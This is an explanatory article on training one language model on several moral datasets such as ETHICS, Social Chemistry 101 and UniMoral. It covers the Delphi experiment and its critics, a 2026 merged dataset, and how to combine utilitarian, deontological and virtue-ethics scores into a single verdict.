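# Training one language model on several moral datasets for balanced moral judgements

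## Moral datasets, value clusters and votes

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. Developers who want such a model to judge right and wrong can train it further on a moral dataset, a collection of situations or actions that people have given moral labels. Each of the many existing datasets covers only part of morality. One is mostly about duties and fairness, another about everyday manners, another about quarrels between flatmates and in-laws. Training on several at once gives wider coverage. But the datasets differ in size, in format and sometimes in what their labels treat as wrong, so the model can end up applying the standards of the biggest or easiest to learn to cases covered by the others. Research on balanced moral judgement concerns how to train one model on several groups of values without serving any of them much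 worse than the rest, and what the model should answer when those values conflict.

### What is in the datasets

Three invented items show the formats in common use.

- A right-or-wrong label. "I told my sister I had fed her cat every day, but I only went twice." Label: wrong.
- A choice between two actions. "Your neighbour asks whether the piano keeps you awake. It does." Action A: say so. Action B: say it doesn't. Label: A.
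- A graded rating. "Leaving a party without saying goodbye to the host." Rating: −1, on a scale from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good).

Later work relies most on ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). It has more than 130,000 items in five parts, and the kind of question varies among the parts.

| Part of ETHICS | What an item contains | What the label records |
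|---|---|---|
| Justice | Someone departs from their usual treatment of a person, or claims to deserve something, and gives a reason | Whether the reason is a reasonable one |
| Deontology | A request and an excuse for not meeting it, or a role and a supposed duty | Whether the excuse or the duty is reasonable |
| Virtue ethics | A short scene and the name of a character trait | Whether the person in the scene shows that trait |
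| Utilitarianism | Two versions of an experience | Which one is more pleasant for the person living it |
| Commonsense morality | A first-person account of an action | Whether the narrator clearly did wrong |

Paid online crowdworkers wrote most of the items. Other workers then relabelled them, and the team discarded items on which these workers disagreed. The longer commonsense items are Reddit posts, which the team kept only if at least 95% of voters agreed about them. ETHICS is therefore, by design, a collection of cases with near-consensus answers. Researchers still argue over how well its labels match the moral theories its categories are named after. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 items in the same five categories, also leaves out examples on which evaluators disagreed.

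*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) is based on 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, a corpus of short stories and the archive of the Dear Abby advice column. Crowdworkers wrote one to five rules of thumb about each situation, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", producing 292,000 rules in total. Workers then described the rules along 12 dimensions, including how good or bad the action is, how many people would probably agree, how much social pressure surrounds it and whether it is legal. The norms are those of English-speaking North America, which Forbes and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

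*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) gave some of those norms to crowdworkers as writing prompts and kept 12,000 of the resulting stories. Each has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, an intention, a moral action with its consequence, and an immoral action with its consequence. The writer decides which action is moral, so nobody votes on the label. As a side effect, the wording can reveal the label. A classifier that saw only the action identified it as moral or immoral 79% to 84% of the time, depending on how the team split the data. Adding the norm, the context and the consequence raised accuracy to 99%, largely because the workers had written happy endings for moral actions and unhappy ones for immoral actions. A model can evidently do very well on a moral dataset by detecting whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone.

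*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) keeps the disagreement that ETHICS discards. It contains 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 626,714 judgements from the replies. Each reply blames the author, the other party, everybody or nobody, or asks for more information, and the dataset stores the full count. In one anecdote, the author shuts the door on a salesperson before the pitch begins, and all seven voters blamed the salesperson. The median story has eight votes, enough to show whether opinion is divided but not to measure precisely how divided it is. A companion set pairs up 10,000 actions, and five crowdworkers per pair picked the less ethical one.

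UniMoral, the most recent of the main sources, adds more languages and moral frameworks. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, had a language model write new dilemmas modelled on those in classic psychology interviews, and added others from Reddit. They translated all the dilemmas from English into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For each scenario, three annotators each chose between two actions. In the longer version of the task, annotators rated from 1 to 5 how far their choice followed rules, did good for the majority, respected rights and showed good character. They also filled in questionnaires about their own moral and cultural values.

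Merging such datasets requires checking what their labels mean. Zeng and Mai (2026), in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, merged ETHICS, UniMoral and Social Chemistry 101. They first had to flip the labels of the commonsense items in ETHICS, where a 1 means that the action is wrong, because elsewhere in the collection a 1 is the favourable answer. Leaving those labels unchanged would train the model to approve of actions that the annotators had condemned.

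Labels can also come from models instead of people. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had a model label moral items by searching for the set of labels that cohere best with one another. They tested this on ETHICS and on Norm Bank, the collection behind the moral-judgement model Delphi. Models they trained on the machine-made labels did as well as models trained on human labels, or better. This method can reduce the cost of labelling, but it feeds the model's existing moral views back into its own training.

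### Frameworks, foundations and groups of people

Three of the five ETHICS headings name moral frameworks, which are systematic views of what makes acts right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines classic utilitarianism as the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce a greater balance of good over bad, counting everyone. Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however good their results. The encyclopedia's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for the organs. If the choice has no other effects, judging by results alone favours killing, while a deontologist forbids it. Virtue ethicists start from character. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), a utilitarian would help a person in need because helping maximises well-being,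 a deontologist because a moral rule requires it, and a virtue ethicist because helping is charitable or benevolent.

Moral Foundations Theory comes from psychology. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* that it describes how people moralise without establishing who is right. Its five original foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each paired with its violation (care with harm, loyalty with betrayal, and so on). People everywhere seem to draw on all five, but weight them differently. Western respondents often put care and fairness first, while respondents in Eastern cultures tend to weight the five more evenly.

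Engineers who want to balance "groups of values" have to decide what counts as a group, because the literature doesn't define one consistently. A value cluster is any set of values or judgements that training or scoring treats as one unit. It can follow a philosophical framework, as in ETHICS, or a psychological theory, as with the foundation labels in Social Chemistry 101. Engineers can also form clusters by grouping people who make similar judgements, whatever their reasons.

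These groupings don't coincide. "It is bad to betray a friend", one of the rules in Social Chemistry 101, belongs under the loyalty foundation. But it doesn't clearly belong to any one ethical framework, since a utilitarian can accept it because betrayal hurts, a deontologist because friendship creates obligations, and a virtue ethicist because betrayal is disloyal. Groups of people don't match either scheme. In UniMoral, each language group held a blend of values. All of them rated good character highly, but Spanish speakers also leaned towards the good of the majority, Russian speakers towards rules, and Arabic and Hindi speakers towards rights. A shared language is also only a rough sign that people judge alike, since the annotators' choices between the two actions split almost evenly overall.

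Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology. They found that 49 built on Moral Foundations Theory and only 26 mentioned any of the three families of ethical theory. At least one paper presented the psychological theory as an ethical framework. Zeng and Mai kept foundations and frameworks in separate columns when they merged their three sources, because the ETHICS items had no foundation labels and the Social Chemistry items had no framework labels. They trained another model to predict the missing labels. A result showing balance across foundations therefore isn't enough to establish balance across frameworks or populations.

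### From labels to a trained model

What a model does depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For each item, the training program compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to make the labelled answer more likely. Emelin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 model that takes a passage as input and outputs a category. For a chat model, developers usually rewrite each item as an instruction and a response, so that the model learns to give its verdict in words. This fine-tuning is one step in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

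Preference data instead record which of two responses a person judged better. From many such comparisons, developers train a reward model, which gives any single response a score. The usual method penalises the model by −log σ(r(A) − r(B)) whenever a person preferred A to B, where r is the score and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the penalty is about 0.31, and if it scores one point lower, about 1.31. Training reduces the penalties until the scores mostly reproduce the human order. The utilitarian part of ETHICS applies the same method to pairs of experiences. Annotators don't give numbers for how pleasant the experiences are, so the scale comes entirely from their comparisons.

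The assistant then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This affects the balance of the assistant's moral judgements because a standard reward model gives each response a single score. If the people who made the comparisons held different values, that score blends those values in proportions that nobody chose.

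### What counts as a vote

Several methods in this field have a model "vote" on a moral question, and the word covers at least three things.

A vote can mean a framework-conditioned judgement, the answer a model gives when the prompt names the framework to judge by. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 each of 680 dilemmas three times, instructing it to reason as a utilitarian, then as a deontologist, then as a virtue ethicist. The resulting 2,040 choices became the labels of their dataset. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) similarly uses five frameworks as "assigned lenses", all from Western philosophy. A vote of this sort reflects the model's interpretation of a theory, and a philosopher who holds the theory may interpret it differently.

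A vote can also mean one of several repeated samples. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on different runs. *CORDA* (2026) puts dilemmas to ten models, samples their choices of action and scores the resulting distribution. If seven of ten samples from one model favour the same action, that shows how settled the model is, but it is little evidence of whether separate judges would agree, because all ten samples come from the same weights. A settled model can also be wrong. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rewarding a model for the quality of its own moral arguments made its verdicts firmer and more stable, but it also made the model readier to accept whatever framing a user supplied, and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell.

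Lastly, a vote can be the ranking of a simulated person. The prompt describes someone, perhaps by nationality, age and answers to a values questionnaire, and the model predicts how that person would order the options. UniMoral could support a simple version with two options, since it links annotators' profiles to the choices they made. Researchers can check a simulated choice against a real one, which they cannot do with a framework-conditioned judgement.

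The same two-to-one split means different things depending on what is being counted. Among three moral frameworks, it is a disagreement between theories; among three samples from one model, it is variation in that model's answers; and among three simulated people, it is a forecast about a population.

### A case that divides the frameworks

In one of An and Du's dilemmas, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy combatant who can't fight now but will soon be able to again. Claude chose to kill when reasoning as a utilitarian, but refused when reasoning as a deontologist or a virtue ethicist. A human utilitarian might object that sparing the wounded gives enemies a reason to surrender. The three frameworks disagreed on only 171 of the 680 dilemmas, even though An and Du used only dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed.

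Those are the cases where the method matters, and researchers take three positions on them. The first is to merge the datasets, train on the pooled labels and have the model return the single verdict the pool supports. The second is to have the model judge under each framework separately and combine the results by a fixed rule. A simple majority, for example, would spare the combatant by two votes to one. The third is to include the disagreement in the answer, so that the user can see that the frameworks give different verdicts and why.

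## Merging the datasets and learning one verdict

Merging is the simplest of the three approaches to build, and its single verdict is easy to use, either as an answer for a person asking for advice or as a label for each sentence in a program filtering many of them.

### The case for pooling

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence of pooling in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They trained a model, Delphi, to predict people's moral judgements of everyday situations, and they argue that a model learns more from examples than from principles because principles often conflict in ordinary life. For example, lying to protect a loved one's feelings breaks the rule against lying, but telling the truth would break the rule against hurting loved ones. In a rule-based system, someone has to rank the two rules in advance for every case. A model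 trained on enough labelled cases can learn how people usually resolve such conflicts.

Pooling also reduces the influence of the engineers' own morals. Engineers who write principles into a system must first decide which principles to consider. Collecting many people's views on simple, familiar situations leaves less of that decision to the engineers, though Jiang and colleagues concede that some value-laden choices remain. They trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to put many moral cases to many people and look for the patterns behind their judgements. Rawls had no practical way to do this on a large scale, but crowdsourcing and neural networks now offer one.

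Delphi's results lend some support to the claim that a bigger and more varied pool helps. The model reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the training examples (at most 1,700) and 93.2% with all of them. Variety also seems to matter. Training on bare actions, such as "speaking", gave 87.1% accuracy, while training on a mixture that also included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", gave 89.7%, even though the mixture was seven times smaller.

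Pooled everyday judgements were also a useful starting point for learning particular frameworks. After further training on 100 examples from each part of ETHICS, Delphi did better than models with the same architecture that had not been trained on the pool. The relative gains ranged from 2.5% to 100.9%.

### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

Delphi was the first large attempt at a merged moral dataset. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built Delphi from UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-weight language model T5-11B with extra training on common-sense questions. They chose UNICORN because moral judgements often depend on knowledge of how the world works. For example, asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin is wrong because the child could get an electric shock.

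They then trained this model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements. Most of its sources are the datasets described earlier. The team also included Social Bias Frames, a set of social media posts labelled for offensive content, to counter prejudice in the other data.

| Source | Items in the Norm Bank | What the team used |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1.5 million | Actions, situations and rules of thumb |
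| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Moral and immoral actions, with their situations and intentions |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | The act of saying or posting something that may be offensive |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short commonsense scenarios only |

The 1.7 million items come from a smaller number of human decisions. Social Chemistry 101 has 292,000 rules of thumb, and the team made more items from its material by attaching situations to actions, turning statements into questions and reversing judgements. For example, they changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and labelled the new statement as one to reject.

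Delphi handles three question formats with one set of weights. In the free-form format, the model takes an action or situation and outputs a class (good, bad or a matter of personal discretion) with a short phrase such as "it's rude". In the yes/no format, it accepts or rejects a moral claim, such as "we should not pay women and men equally". In the relative format, it picks the more acceptable of two actions. The action pairs came from a fifth source, Scruples.

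On unseen items from the Norm Bank, Delphi gave the right judgement 92.8% of the time. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when the prompt included worked examples. Delphi had an advantage because its training items shared their wording and labelling conventions with the test items. Even so, the result shows that one model can learn a large, mixed pool of moral labels well.

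We learn much less about balance from the Delphi experiment. Social Chemistry 101 supplies almost nine tenths of the Norm Bank, and ETHICS supplies little more than 1%. If the test items follow the same proportions, Delphi could get every ETHICS item wrong and lose less than two points of overall accuracy. Its ETHICS training items also include none of the justice, deontology, virtue or utilitarian material. Delphi merged several datasets, but nearly all of them record everyday American opinion about how to behave, so the experiment did not test whether a merged dataset can hold competing frameworks.

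### From the demo to the journal version

The team put Delphi on a public website in October 2021, and visitors sent it more than four million queries. Some of the answers were absurd. Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, reported that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, but not $15 billion. Other visitors got it to produce verdicts that were racist or sexist, or that condoned genocide. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it required visitors to tick three boxes accepting terms of use.

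The team also selected about 78,000 of the queries, many about race, gender and other identities, and had annotators correct Delphi's wrong answers. They trained a new version, Delphi+, on these corrections and the Norm Bank. To measure the effect, they combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, producing statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers denied the right in 1.3% of cases, compared with 0.7% for Delphi+. The original model's low average error rate hid a concentration of errors about poor, homeless and lower-class people, even though the test involved no real moral disagreement.

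The team makes more modest claims in the 2025 journal version than in the 2021 preprint. They now describe a system that predicts "the moral judgements of US participants", rather than one for commonsense moral reasoning, and state that the annotators were mainly educated, white crowdworkers. They leave out Scruples and the relative format, and add comparisons with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 79.4% and 79.5% on the Norm Bank. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures don't show that a specially trained model would still beat a current general one.

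The journal version also gives principles a larger role. Rawls later came to think that considered principles and popular judgements should correct each other, and Jiang and colleagues built a system called Delphi-Hybrid on this idea. For each query, it collects Delphi's judgements of the whole event, of its parts and of several paraphrases. It adds judgements from ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", which the team took from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A solver then looks for the most consistent set of these judgements, giving extra weight to Delphi's judgement of the whole event, and a majority vote within that set decides the verdict.

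Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult queries from the public website but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The method behind the gain weakens the original argument, because somebody had to choose Gert's rules and set the weights. The team say they chose Gert's rules only as a demonstration and that other rules would also work.

### Objections to Delphi, and the replies

The sharpest criticism came soon after the release, when Talat, Blix and four colleagues attacked both the pooled datasets and the idea of drawing verdicts from them in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They published a peer-reviewed version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, in 2022.

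Talat and colleagues write that merely combining datasets does not make the result diverse, and they object that the sources in this pool overlap. The Reddit forum behind Scruples also supplies much of Social Chemistry 101 and, through it, Moral Stories. ETHICS contains some Reddit material too. In the original papers that report who the annotators were, most were white Americans. This overlap makes pooling less likely to cancel out the quirks of each source. When three datasets draw on the same forum, their agreement is weak evidence that people elsewhere would agree.

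Jiang and colleagues largely accept this point in the journal version, where they call for data from a wider, ideally worldwide, population. They also report that Delphi wrongly calls eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it offensive. But they reject the broader conclusion that moral differences make the project hopeless. They argue that research in comparative law, anthropology and psychology shows that moral systems have a good deal in common. This is a reasonable defence of pooling for cases such as murder or theft, but it offers little help with cases that divide people, where the choice of method makes a difference.

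The critics also found judgements in the pool that are hardly moral. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy is "it's bad", which is a health warning. The team reply that they deliberately included both moral norms and social conventions, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between the two. This would justify keeping rules about table manners but not the soy milk verdict, because avoiding an allergen isn't a social convention either.

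A deeper objection is about whether Delphi describes moral views or prescribes them. The Delphi team say that the model describes what people think. Talat and colleagues answer that a system that responds to a situation with "it's wrong" is telling its user what ought to be done, whatever its makers intended. A survey reports that 70% of respondents disapprove and leaves readers to decide what to make of it, whereas Delphi turns such a finding into a verdict.

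The team replies that they release the Norm Bank without endorsing its judgements, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. Their own experiments weaken this defence. In one, they had Delphi choose among candidate sentences for a story so that a second model would write more morally positive fiction. Despite the disclaimer, the team used Delphi's predictions as a moral standard there. The defence is stronger when Delphi only reports likely opinion to a person who then decides.

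Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgements. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average comes close to the truth because the ox has a weight that can be checked. Moral questions have no such measure, and a majority can be wrong. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which is widespread in parts of Europe and which a model could learn from a crowd there.

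Training on a pool of labelled items favours the largest group. It normally minimises the sum of −log p(j | s) over all items, where s is the description of a situation, j is the human judgement and p is the probability the model gives to that judgement. The sum is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions of the labels in the pool. Suppose a certain kind of white lie is labelled acceptable in 900 items from one dataset and wrong in 100 items from another, and the wording does not reveal which dataset an item came from. The sum is then lowest when the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 90%. If the model must return its most probable verdict, it will always return "acceptable", and the second dataset will have no influence on the answer.

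Engineers can repeat the smaller dataset until the two have equal weight, but then they have decided how much each view should count, which pooling was supposed to spare them. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that the average alone is enough, and they respond to the worry about prejudice with Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid, which both deliberately correct the crowd's judgements.

Talat and colleagues would rather not have machines give moral verdicts at all. They argue that ethical views change through debate, and that a model gives people nobody to debate with or hold responsible. They add that seat belts made cars safer without any grasp of morality, and that AI systems could likewise have safety features without moral judgement. Jiang and colleagues reply that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, too fast and too often for regulation and human supervision to catch everything.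 They leave it to theorists and society at large to decide whether a better successor should ever give people ethical advice.

### What the pool taught Delphi

A second group of critics, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), tested what sort of morality Delphi had learned from the merged datasets. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, they gave the public version of Delphi three standard psychology questionnaires. People answer these on a scale of agreement, but Delphi could only output good, bad or neutral, so for two of the questionnaires the researchers wrote several versions of each statement and counted how often Delphi's answers supported it.

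Delphi's answers gave most weight to personal autonomy, ahead of religious purity and community. Among the moral foundations, they gave most weight to care and fairness and least to loyalty. On a scale of utilitarian beliefs, they agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with no statement that harming some people is justified for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues note that this resembles the outlook of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of the labels. None of the source datasets recorded their annotators' politics, so the evidence for this link is indirect and comes from surveys of who does this kind of paid online work.

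Some of Delphi's answers also did not fit the profile. Although it rejected harm for the greater good in the questionnaire, it approved of diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. It disapproved of pushing a man off a bridge for the same result, a distinction many people also make. It condemned the disgusting but harmless acts in five stories, though people who care mainly about autonomy tend to tolerate such acts. It called 11 of 16 breaches of mere convention wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. It disagreed both with the claim that following tradition can never be wrong and with the claim that it may be wrong. Some of these answers may come from the method, because Delphi was sensitive to wording and the questionnaires were written for people.

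A user who saw only one verdict on abortion would not learn that Americans are divided over it. Press reports said that an early version of Delphi called abortion murder, but the version that Fraser and colleagues tested called it acceptable. In a 2021 poll they cite, 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal in all or most. Either verdict leaves out the views of tens of millions of people.

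In a revised preprint, Jiang and colleagues list this study among the work that followed theirs. In the journal version, they similarly admit that Delphi mainly reflects the expectations of part of the US population. Delphi-Hybrid, which is partly a response to the inconsistencies, uses a solver to remove judgements that contradict one another, but it still chooses one verdict.

### A merger that keeps the frameworks' names

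Zeng and Mai published the most relevant recent merger in July 2026. They combined ETHICS, UniMoral and Social Chemistry 101 into 421,662 samples and, unlike the Delphi team, recorded which framework each label belongs to.

Zeng and Mai first gave every item three fields: a scenario, the name of a value framework and a label. In the merged set, the invented confession from the previous section, "I told my sister I had fed her cat every day, but I only went twice," has the framework "commonsense" and the label 0, flipped from the 1 that ETHICS uses for wrong actions. They also split each utilitarian pair into two items, one for each choice, and labelled the more pleasant choice 1.

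UniMoral's ratings, which run from 1 to 5 for each framework, needed a larger change. Zeng and Mai converted 1 and 2 to 0, converted 4 and 5 to 1, and discarded every 3. The resulting labels are easy to train on, but they leave out the ratings where annotators were least committed. The conversion may also change what a rating means. An annotator can give a low rating for following rules because no rule was relevant to the choice, but the converted label means that the action is wrong by the standards of deontology.

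They joined each action from Social Chemistry 101 with the annotator's judgement of it to form one scenario. When annotators had linked a rule to several moral foundations, the item became several items, one for each foundation. Because these scenarios already contain a verdict, such as "it's rude", a later label of 1 could mean approval of either the action or the criticism of it.

Some sources had no framework or foundation labels, so Zeng and Mai trained two copies of ModernBERT, a model that sorts text into categories, to supply them. The first copy takes a scenario and the name of one of six types of ethics: deontology, utilitarianism, justice, virtue, commonsense or rights. It outputs 1 if the scenario is morally acceptable by that standard and 0 if it isn't. They ran each unlabelled scenario through it once for each type.

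This labelling tool is itself one model that makes framework-conditioned judgements. Its weights stay fixed, and only the framework named in the input changes. Zeng and Mai built it to label data, but it does on a small scale what the second of the three approaches requires. It did well on held-out items overall, though less well on commonsense morality than on the other types. Those scores don't show that it can apply any framework to any case. ETHICS pairs each scenario with a single framework, so a model can do well on it by recognising the style of item that goes with each framework's name. Only UniMoral presents the same scenario under several frameworks, and most of the missing labels were in Social Chemistry 101, which has a style of its own.

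The second copy of ModernBERT takes a scenario and a moral foundation and outputs a rating from 0 to 4. The version that Zeng and Mai chose gave the correct rating 54% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time. The 96% figure makes the model look more accurate than it is, because low ratings were rare in the training data and a guess of 3 would usually be within one step. Many labels in the merged set are this small model's estimates, and a model trained on them will learn the small model's mistakes along with the human judgements.

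Finally, they had GPT-5.2 write instruction and response templates, and combined these at random with the labelled items. This turned the table into the kind of data developers use to train chat models.

### How much moral data to mix in

Zeng and Mai then asked how much of this material a model should get. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion weights, on mixtures of their moral data and Tülu 3, a general instruction dataset. The share of moral data ranged from 0% to 100%.

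Adding moral data did no visible harm to the other skills of a model of this size. On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model averaged 68.5 before the training and between 70.8 and 71.2 after it, whatever the mixture. Even the model trained only on moral data improved, which Zeng and Mai attribute to practice in following instructions.

For the moral side, they tested whether a model's choices match its stated values. In the first task, the model outputs whether it agrees with a value. In the second, it gets a situation and chooses between an action that fits the value and one that goes against it. The two answers are consistent if both accept the value or both reject it. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1.

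| Share of moral data | F1 for agreement between value and action |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8485 |
| 10% | 0.8521 |
| 40% | 0.8486 |
| 70% | 0.8378 |

The best mixture scores 0.0036 higher than training with no moral data, and the best and worst scores are less than 0.015 apart. Zeng and Mai trained one model per setting. Repeating a run with the examples in a different random order would change the score slightly, so without repeat runs nobody can tell whether 0.0036 is more than chance. The steady decline between 10% and 70% suggests a real effect, but it may have little to do with values. Zeng and Mai suggest that a large share of moral data may simply make a small model worse at following the test's instructions. The original model and the one trained only on moral data could not be scored, because neither answered the first task in the required format. Zeng and Mai say that their results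 should not be treated as conclusive.

More runs would make the comparison more reliable, but it would still measure consistency rather than balance. A model that rejects loyalty when asked about it and then always chooses the disloyal action gets a perfect score, as does a model that embraces loyalty and acts on it. A model could ignore four of the five moral foundations and still score 1.0. The experiment also varied the amount of moral data relative to general data, but it didn't test the effect of changing the proportions of ETHICS, UniMoral and Social Chemistry 101 within the moral data. To find out whether one source crowds out another, researchers would have to change those proportions and score each value cluster separately. The merged set makes this possible because it can be divided by framework, and Zeng and Mai propose that others use it this way.

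## Judging under each framework and combining the scores

Nobody can tell from a pooled model's verdict how much each value cluster contributed. Engineers who keep the frameworks separate get a score from each one, but must then decide how to weight the scores.

### Why keep the frameworks apart

A judgement made under a named theory can be right or wrong by that theory's own standard. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) gives this as its first argument for judging under each theory separately. Someone who rejects utilitarianism can still say whether a utilitarian model has applied it correctly. Delphi's verdicts on divisive questions have no comparable standard, because Delphi predicts the opinions of people who disagree with each other on those questions.

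The check is less straightforward than this suggests. Utilitarians disagree about particular cases, perhaps including the wounded soldier, and the check works only if the training labels follow the theory.

The case for explicit weights seems stronger. An engineer who gives deontology a weight of 0.3 has to write the number down, and a critic can change it to 0.5 and see which verdicts change. Testing the same change on a merged dataset would require retraining the model. Separate models can also be replaced: Takeshita and colleagues suggest that a Delphi-like model for each culture could take the place of the three theories, with the scores combined in the same way.

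### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory is correct. The best-known proposal for acting under it, maximising expected choiceworthiness, adapts the usual way of handling uncertainty about facts. A gambler can calculate what a bet is worth by multiplying each prize by its probability and adding up the results. Similarly, a morally uncertain person multiplies each theory's score for an action by their credence in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total.

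Combining the scores is difficult because theories don't all give the same kind of number. Kyle Bogosian adapted the method for machines in 2017, and Takeshita and colleagues follow his version, which has four steps. In these steps, c is a theory's credence and CW(a) is the choiceworthiness it gives to action a.

1. Merge the theories whose scores share a scale. Two versions of utilitarianism might both count years of healthy life. Their merged credence is c₁ + c₂, and their merged score is (c₁·CW₁(a) + c₂·CW₂(a)) / (c₁ + c₂). With credences of 0.2 and 0.1 and scores of 9 and 6, the merged theory has a credence of 0.3 and a score of 8.
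2. Turn rankings into numbers. Some theories, including many forms of deontology, only rank actions. A modified Borda count gives each action the number of actions ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Three actions without ties get 2, 0 and −2.
3. Normalise. Divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread: N(a) = CW(a) / sd.
4. Add up the normalised scores by credence, E(a) = c₁·N₁(a) + c₂·N₂(a) + …, and choose the action with the highest E.

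Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) states the principle behind the third step, which is that a theory's influence should be proportional to its credence, whatever the scale of its scores. Otherwise an engineer could make utilitarianism dominate the combined scores by rating actions out of 100 under utilitarianism and out of 1 under the other theories.

### What normalisation changes

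Suppose that three frameworks have equal credence and score three actions as follows. The last column gives the total after the third step.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Virtue ethics | Raw sum | Normalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 22.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 26.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 22.4 |

The raw sum selects A, even though A comes last under two of the three frameworks, because the utilitarian scores vary eight times as much as the others, with a standard deviation of 0.327 against 0.041 for each of the other two frameworks. After each framework's scores are divided by their standard deviation, A leads B by 1.22 under utilitarianism, but B leads A by 2.45 under each of deontology and virtue ethics, so the sum selects B.

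Normalisation is an improvement if the deontological scores are close together only because that model tends to give moderate scores. But the three actions may really be almost equally acceptable to a deontologist and very different to a utilitarian. Normalisation then gives full weight to deontological differences that are close to zero. Deontological scores of 0.4999, 0.5 and 0.49995 would produce exactly the same normalised gaps.

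The result also depends on which actions are on the list. Nobody would choose an action D that scores 0.1 under utilitarianism and 0 under the other two frameworks, but adding it to the list raises the deontological standard deviation from 0.04 to 0.20. This shrinks B's advantage, and A wins again. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, warn that normalisation can break the principle that irrelevant alternatives shouldn't affect a choice.

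To fix this, Bogosian proposes measuring the spread over a broad set of representative actions. A case that matters little to a deontologist would then get small deontological scores, because the divisor would come from cases that matter more. If each framework's scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 over that set, A would win whether or not D was included. Takeshita and colleagues found it too hard to decide which actions are representative, so they used only the actions under comparison. Their system therefore has both weaknesses.

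### A test with three models

Takeshita and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of DeBERTa-v3, a 2021 text classifier, on the utilitarian, deontological and virtue parts of ETHICS. They used the utilitarian model's output directly as a score. For deontology, they entered "I am a human" followed by the action, and used the predicted probability that the action was permissible. For virtue, they tested each action against 695 character traits, took the trait with the highest predicted probability, and scored the action by how positive that trait is in a dictionary of word sentiment, so an action matched to "dishonest" would get a low score.

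All three theories received equal weight because, in a survey, 32% of philosophers favoured consequentialism (the family that includes utilitarianism), 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics.

The team then tested the models on short commonsense items from ETHICS, a part of the dataset they had not trained any of the models on. The utilitarian model judged 76.5% correctly, the deontological model 71.5% and the virtue model 77.1%. Combined, the three models reached 82.3%. However, the team did use 1,000 commonsense training items to set the utilitarian model's cut-off between right and wrong.

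A gain of five points over the best single model is respectable, but it probably has little to do with moral uncertainty. The commonsense items have near-consensus answers, so a model whose answer differed from the others' was usually wrong, and averaging several predictors tends to cancel such errors. Takeshita and colleagues did not test the system on dilemmas, where the theories can give different verdicts even when each is applied correctly.

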